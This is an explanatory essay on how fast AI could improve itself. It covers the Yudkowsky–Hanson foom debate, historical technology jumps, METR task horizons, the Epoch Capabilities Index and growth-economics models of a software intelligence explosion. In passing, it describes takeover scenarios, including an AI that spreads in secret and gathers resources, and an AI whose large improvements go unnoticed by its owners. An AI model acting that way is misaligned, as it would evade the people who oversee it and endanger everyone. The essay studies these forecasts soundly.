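The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(cI₀), when intelligence becomes infinite. A real system would run into physical limits first. The table compares these cases with a third, in which recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence. In all three, the first doubling takes one year.

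| Intelligence compared with the start | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falling | Recalcitrance rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 times | 2 years | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 8 times | 3 years | 1.75 years | 21 years |
| 16 times | 4 years | 1.875 years | 85 years |
| Infinite | never | 2 years | never |

Someone who saw only the first doubling could not tell which column the world was in. The formula also makes Yudkowsky's choice between a stall and an explosion look too stark. If recalcitrance fell only slightly, so that each doubling took 7% less time than the last, growth would look ordinary for a long time, and intelligence would become infinite only after about fifteen years. If each doubling took 7% longer than the last, growth would slow very gradually and never stall. So people could follow the process over a fairly wide range of conditions.

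The formula's main weakness is that nobody can measure its terms. Intelligence has no natural unit, and changing the scale changes the shape of the curve, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The straight-line rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore can't show which column applies. Nobody can observe recalcitrance separately either. If progress doubles, researchers may have worked harder or the problem may have become easier, and the formula fits both explanations.

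Yudkowsky tried to make the question more empirical in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted in the book of the debate. In it he discusses the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side state its view as a precise growth curve, so that researchers could rule out curves that conflict with the history of brains, computer chips and chess programs. The report is mostly a research programme and does not settle on a curve. Economists have since tried to estimate such returns for AI software.

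### AlphaGo Zero

The debate revived in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side. The new program had a simpler design than the old one and used none of the Go knowledge people had collected over centuries. About two years earlier, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Machines had since crossed the whole range of expert human play without rewriting their own code, so he argued that something resembling a foom did not even require self-improvement.

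Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that small teams often make large, sudden gains in narrow software. To show that one project could overtake the world, Yudkowsky would need evidence that software for *general* intelligence also improves through a few large advances, unlike most other products.

Hanson's reply was partly right. Go provides a perfect simulator and an unmistakable winner, so a program can easily play millions of practice games, which is impossible for most jobs. The advantage also spread beyond DeepMind. By mid-2018, Facebook had released an open program of the same kind that beat professionals. But AlphaGo Zero showed that a general learning method could make a large store of human expertise unnecessary, which Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge had given little reason to expect.

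### What later AI supports

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about general methods. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense fact by fact, and expected emulations to arrive before other AI. Instead, one way of training neural networks produced systems that translate, program and prove theorems. But Yudkowsky did not foresee which method would do this. In 2002 he wrote that neural networks could be trained on many problems but were "not generally intelligent".

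Hanson was closer to being right about knowledge and computing power. He said in 2011 that future machines would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need far less data. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. A good 2008 desktop would have needed about 300 million years to train Grok 4. This doesn't refute his guess, which was about the best possible design, but the first highly capable systems certainly did not come from a small project in a basement.

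Even with hindsight, people disagree about who was right on these points. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Hanson was right about human knowledge. Another thinks Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing parts of old ones. Developers do copy abilities by distillation, though, which spreads them even when no one shares parts.

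The evidence on insights is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in training efficiency to two ideas, the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data. This fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea that progress comes from thousands of equally small steps. But the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power, so a small team would have gained much less from it. Google also published the design, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

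Hanson has so far been right that no single project would get far ahead of the others. In September 2026, the best model's lead on Epoch's index was equal to less than two months of progress. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises Yudkowsky's belief that a small organisation might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. The leading developers now spend far more on computing than any small organisation could.

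Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has clearly won the argument about speed. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply within months, and AI progress as a whole has outpaced most forecasts. But general ability has risen over years, through many releases, with people directing the work. That is slower than the foom Yudkowsky described, and closer to the fast but continuous rise that the AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for.

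These points don't settle the original bet, because no AI yet improves itself entirely without people. Yudkowsky had also allowed for something like the present situation. In one of his scenarios, researchers who only partly understand their AI push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability, using so much hardware that it can't leap ahead by acquiring more. He thought this less likely than an early foom.

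Yudkowsky seemed to rule out gradual progress in which AI passes from roughly human to mildly superhuman ability and keeps improving at a steady pace. Current models are already superhuman in parts of mathematics and write most of the code at some AI companies, with no explosion so far. This is some evidence against his view. It would be much stronger evidence if AI had reached a similar level in AI research as a whole without an explosion, but that research still depends on people.

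Neither man has persuaded the other. In 2023 Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one AI very unlikely, because it would require a long series of improbable steps, including enormous improvements that the system's owners failed to notice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument relies less on a foom than Yudkowsky's did in 2008. In the book's main story, an AI spreads in secret and gathers resources before it becomes vastly more intelligent.

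## Do technologies jump? Historical discontinuities and the record of AI progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which past events AI progress would resemble. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who also ran the surveys of AI researchers, later searched the history of technology more systematically for jumps.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

Discover magazine reported that the group offered rewards for examples of sudden progress, ideally with measurements over time. The group eventually studied 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Many were on the list because somebody already suspected a jump, so the results probably overstate how often ordinary technologies jump.

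For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier data along a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated when that trend would have reached the new value. They measured the size of the jump by how many years early the record came. Suppose the record length for bridges had been growing by 10 metres a year, and a year after the last record somebody built a bridge 500 metres longer. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 50 years, so the jump is 49 years.

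*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress and stood out clearly from the trend. They are the first great Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor found in 1987. Five more were clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress.

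About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but on average a trend had only one per thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in any given decade.

### Explosives before and after 1945

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, doubling about once every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated about 4,500, or 2,250 times the previous best. At the old rate, that increase of just over eleven doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gives about 7,000 years. The estimate depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data, but every curve the group tried gave more than 3,000 years.

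There is no sign that early atomic bombs brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 from an extra atomic bomb in 1946, and about $10,500 from TNT itself in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts suggests in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and usually find many small ones.

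### What the jumps had in common

The wider data fit that suggestion. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps of any size in trends that tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in other trends. Some of the record-breakers were also poor products. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, up from a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and its owners apparently never filled its holds.

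Several jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the 1,600 miles needed. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. People could have predicted this jump from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the transatlantic record alone.

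Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, worked only below about 30 kelvin until 1986. A new material raised this limit to over 90 kelvin in 1987, and related materials reached about 125 kelvin the next year. Grace concludes that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

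Whether an event counts as a jump can depend on the curve fitted to past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that allows for this cuts the jump to between 11 and 13 years.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a large jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

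### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would follow the usual pattern, in which a worse version of a technology comes first. If many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody will build a version that barely works, and others will pay for it. AI that could double the world economy in a year should therefore come after AI that could make it grow by 50% a year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI arrives, and he expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then.

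Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has lately grown by about 3%. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. AI Impacts points out that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

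A takeoff can fail the slow-takeoff test without any jump if AI output grows fast enough. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 unit a year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total went from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the takeoff would pass easily.

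Yudkowsky rejected the test for another reason. He expected the economy to keep growing at ordinary rates until an AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because crude versions of a technology may change very little. For example, people kept using horses for years after the first cars appeared.

### Humans and chimpanzees

As in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human intelligence. Chimpanzees are in some sense a worse version of people, but they don't have a slightly worse version of our civilisation. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he infers that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that an AI could be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He says the evidence only "lightly" suggests this. The argument doesn't depend on the AI improving itself.

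Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for producing technology. Small changes might have made them much better at learning from one another if that had been useful. AI developers look for useful abilities directly, so they should find such changes early. This is a good answer for abilities that developers can measure, such as programming, but a weaker one for abilities they can't measure and therefore can't select for.

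### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that they would predict differently and that would be settled before any takeoff began. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of a gold-medal score by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

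In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better. He gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this kind of question. The shift is modest, since both thought gold unlikely. The result is also clearer evidence of fast progress than of a jump, because a Google DeepMind system had already scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though it took up to three days on a problem.

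### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. In arithmetic, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and scores rose sharply once the models reached about 13 billion parameters. If dangerous or valuable abilities emerge this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and find that it has an ability they didn't expect.

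Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a test accepts only perfect answers, a model that gets one digit wrong scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

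The arithmetic is simple. If a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of getting each one right is *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% hardly changes the right-hand column, while raising it from 80% to 99% takes a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Somebody tracking the left-hand column would not be surprised by this jump, just as somebody tracking the range of aeroplanes would have expected the Atlantic record to fall.

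The jump in the right-hand column is still real, because a proof with one false step is invalid and customers pay for finished work. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests, even under smoother scoring rules, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level.

### How METR measures task horizons

The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job it can do, so an agent that gets 99.5% right has the same chance of completing 138. This is only a rough model, because real agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) did find that agents had more trouble with long chains of actions than with single steps.

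METR's task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. It pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

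Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. An agent with that horizon still may not be able to replace an experienced employee for two days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

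| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

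The Mythos figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) and refers to METR's newer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

The time horizons of individual models are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times and found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

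### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of task. Any single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore joins many benchmarks together, nearly 40 of them when it launched the index, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores:

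expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

The constant *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 for two tests, one easy and one harder. If model A scores 50% on the easy test and model B scores 88%, B's ability is 2 units higher than A's. If B scores 50% on the harder test and model C scores 88%, C is 2 units above B and so 4 above A, although A and C never took the same test.

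Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 170 on mathematics alone but only 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place.

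The ECI has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. A rise from 130 to 140 may not even be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes this objection to every measure of AI. Benchmarks can at best rank models, without the equal intervals of a thermometer. For example, the step from an Olympiad gold medal to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fourteen months later looks enormous, but no scale shows how many years of ordinary progress it equals.

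Task horizons have real units but a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without any unusual gain in ability.

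### A steeper trend with only small jumps

Progress has clearly sped up on the tasks these measures cover. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) recalculated this in January with more tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. But growth has been faster recently. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and Faisal reports about 3.6 months as of November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year.

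If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about 5.5 hours instead of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

Epoch AI tested the acceleration in April by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply, so these models brought both a jump and a faster trend, as new superconductors did. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning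 tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The jump to reasoning models was small by AI Impacts' standard. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, an ECI score of 136.6, which is 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the gap equals about 13 months of progress at that rate. The task horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This took two and a half months, compared with the nine it would have taken at the original rate. No model has stayed ahead for long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, longer than any later model.

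The record up to December 2026 favours Christiano's view that capability rises without large jumps, though it has risen faster than he expected. But AI Impacts' measure of a jump, the number of years it is ahead of trend, suits slow technologies better than fast ones. To be ten years ahead of a seven-month doubling trend, a model would need a time horizon about 145,000 times the expected one, such as seventy years of full-time work instead of one hour. A two-year jump would go unnoticed in the history of shipbuilding, but in AI it would be an elevenfold increase even at the old seven-month rate and a hundredfold increase at the present rate.

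A steeper trend also needs a cause that keeps operating, such as reinforcement learning on ever more tasks or AI that speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the second of these causes. A jump, by contrast, can come from one discovery or from a new algorithm that suddenly puts a hardware overhang to use.

### Why ability is getting harder to measure

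METR's latest results appeared on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that measuring this progress has become harder. One reason is that the tests have too few long tasks for current models. METR (2026) noted in February that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set it was using in May. With so few long tasks, a couple of lucky successes can change the estimate greatly. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

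METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each spent a 160-hour month on each of 50 tasks, the testing would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's work. At the present pace, models would go from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months. METR therefore has to estimate how long many of the tasks take people instead of measuring it.

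The other difficulty is that much important work has no answer a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its own researchers' job, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did rate the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal grades are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) also reports that time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's figures suggest.

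This matters for Yudkowsky's argument about the last gear. If judgment is what current models lack, a sudden improvement in it could make all their other skills much more useful, and we have no established trend from which to predict that improvement.

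## Can software alone drive an intelligence explosion? The economic models

Researchers have tried to work out what would happen if AI took over the research that improves it, using equations from the economics of growth. Benchmark trends don't show this, because they only measure how fast AI has improved so far. Most of these models are about a software intelligence explosion, in which better software makes AI better at improving software, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips is fixed. This could happen much faster than an explosion that had to wait for new chip factories.

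### The growth equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research leads to growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

For AI, A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number that each achieve twice as much. E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

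The exponent λ accounts for effort wasted when people work in parallel, since two teams may try the same idea or wait for each other's results. With λ at 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given effort by about 29%.

While people do the research, growth slows down unless ever more of them work on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern. But if AI does all the research on fixed chips, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it increases only if

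r = λ/β > 1

Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the effort, which multiplies the speed of progress by 1.52, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.41. The next doubling therefore takes about 93% as long. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes one month.

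| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 11 months | 20 months | 42 months |
| 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 13 months | 30 months | 98 months |
| Infinite | 15 months | never | never |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink as they do in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance falls slightly, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 15 months. But when r is 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold in 14 months, so progress could be extremely fast without an explosion.

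In reality, software can't become infinitely good, because a chip can do only a limited number of operations per second and every useful task requires some. As software approaches that limit, improvements must get harder to find, r must fall below 1, and progress must slow. The question is how much software would improve before that happened.

### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. If software improves at a steady rate, extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when software (A) grows r times as fast as research effort (E), so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E.

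Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers. Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

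These estimates probably overstate r for a software explosion, in which the number of chips would stay fixed. Over the same years, researchers also got more chips for their experiments, so the number of researchers understates how fast total research effort grew. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale, some of the measured software progress also depended on larger training runs.

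The estimates for image recognition, however, cover only efficiency and leave out improvements that let AI do new things, which Eth and Davidson consider more important. Including these improvements would raise the estimate of r, but it is hard to say by how much.

### How many years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used the equation to make a forecast. It starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's chips stay fixed from then on and that nobody slows the research to check its safety.

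They draw three numbers at random from ranges, over and over, and simulate the result each time:

- **Initial speed-up.** The company has 900 times as much research labour, but they expect its software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In one survey, five AI researchers thought overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast.
- **Returns to research.** They adjust the historical estimates for fixed chips and for the fact that AI researchers would get more capable, not just more numerous. This gives an r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
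- **Distance to the limit.** They guess that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient (10^6 to 10^16) before it reached its limit.

Part of the last range comes from comparing AI with people. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. If the first AI able to automate research took 10^28 FLOP to train, software would have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning. Any further gain depends on how much more efficient than human learning software could become, and the authors admit that estimating this involves a good deal of guesswork.

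They conclude there is about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in at least ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means what better software and more chips together used to achieve in a year. They assume software contributed half of that, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

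Their 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up largely reflects the range they chose for r. They treat every doubling within that range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above 1, where progress accelerates. A slightly lower range would have made acceleration unlikely.

At the median values, the initial speed-up also matters far more than the acceleration. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, which is three or four doublings if the limit is a million-fold away and about nine if it is 10^16-fold away. With λ at 0.6, progress at its fastest would be only 17% to 43% faster than just after the initial speed-up. To get ten years of progress in one, r generally has to start well above 1 and the limit must be far away.

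The forecast also doesn't estimate when a company will be able to automate all its research. In 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth of effective compute (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029. The experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the experienced forecasters 8%.

### Experiments need chips

A company that suddenly had 900 times as many researchers could not give each of them as many chips as its human researchers had. The researchers might think of thousands of promising ideas a day and be able to test only a few. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

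Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, if chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. A common formula that builds this in is

E = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and the halves give them equal weight. The table shows what happens to research effort if C stays fixed and L grows:

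| σ | 900 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the effort | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 89 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 30 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 2 | 240 times | about 250,000 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of chips eventually limits what any number of researchers can do. That limit may be far off, as it is when σ is 0.9. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, in which case a shortage of chips never imposes a hard limit but still reduces the value of extra labour.

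Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They collected data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and looked at how these companies changed their mix of compute and researchers as relative prices changed. In their baseline version, which counts the compute each company had for research, they found that labour and compute are substitutes, with σ above 1.

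Their other version assumes that a useful experiment must be about as large as the best models of its time. If a laboratory has five times as many chips but each experiment needs five times as much compute, it can run no more experiments than before. Under this assumption, the same data imply that labour and compute are complements, with σ below 1. So the answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale.

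Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale supports the pessimistic version. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that laboratories may have found methods that work at large scale because they kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academics already do. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments every year.

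Better data would help more than further argument. A laboratory could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, then compare their progress. Such an experiment would be expensive, so the laboratory could instead ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Retraining takes time

In the growth equation, software improves continuously. In practice, many improvements have no effect until a company trains a new model, which can take months.

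In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that progress cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time between generations of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each new model takes three months to build and the gain doubles each time, so that the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times and the third eight times. After two years, AI would be about 69 billion times as good as at the start. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite.

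Progress would also remain fast if each generation took some minimum time. If r is 1.2, the first doubling takes a month, and no doubling can take less than half a month, acceleration would stop after ten doublings. Software would then keep doubling 24 times a year, a 17-million-fold annual improvement, until it neared its limits.

When efficiency doubles, companies can also train an equally good model in half the time, though they give up the better model they could have trained in the original time. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation that uses some of the software progress to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusion did not change. Improvements to the harness around a model, like those in AIDE², need no retraining.

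### Hardware and partial automation

These models leave out new chips and start with AI that can already do all the research. An earlier model, which Davidson published in 2023 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, includes hardware and covers the years before that point. In it, companies spend more on chips as AI gets more useful, AI helps design better chips, and software improves. As AI gains effective compute, it can do a larger share of the tasks that people do, including AI research.

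Automating only some research tasks still speeds up research because people can concentrate on the rest. The share left to people limits the speed-up to tenfold if AI does 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold if it does 99%. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, but research accelerates considerably before then.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. That is much faster than most economists would have expected, but it would leave people time to anticipate it.

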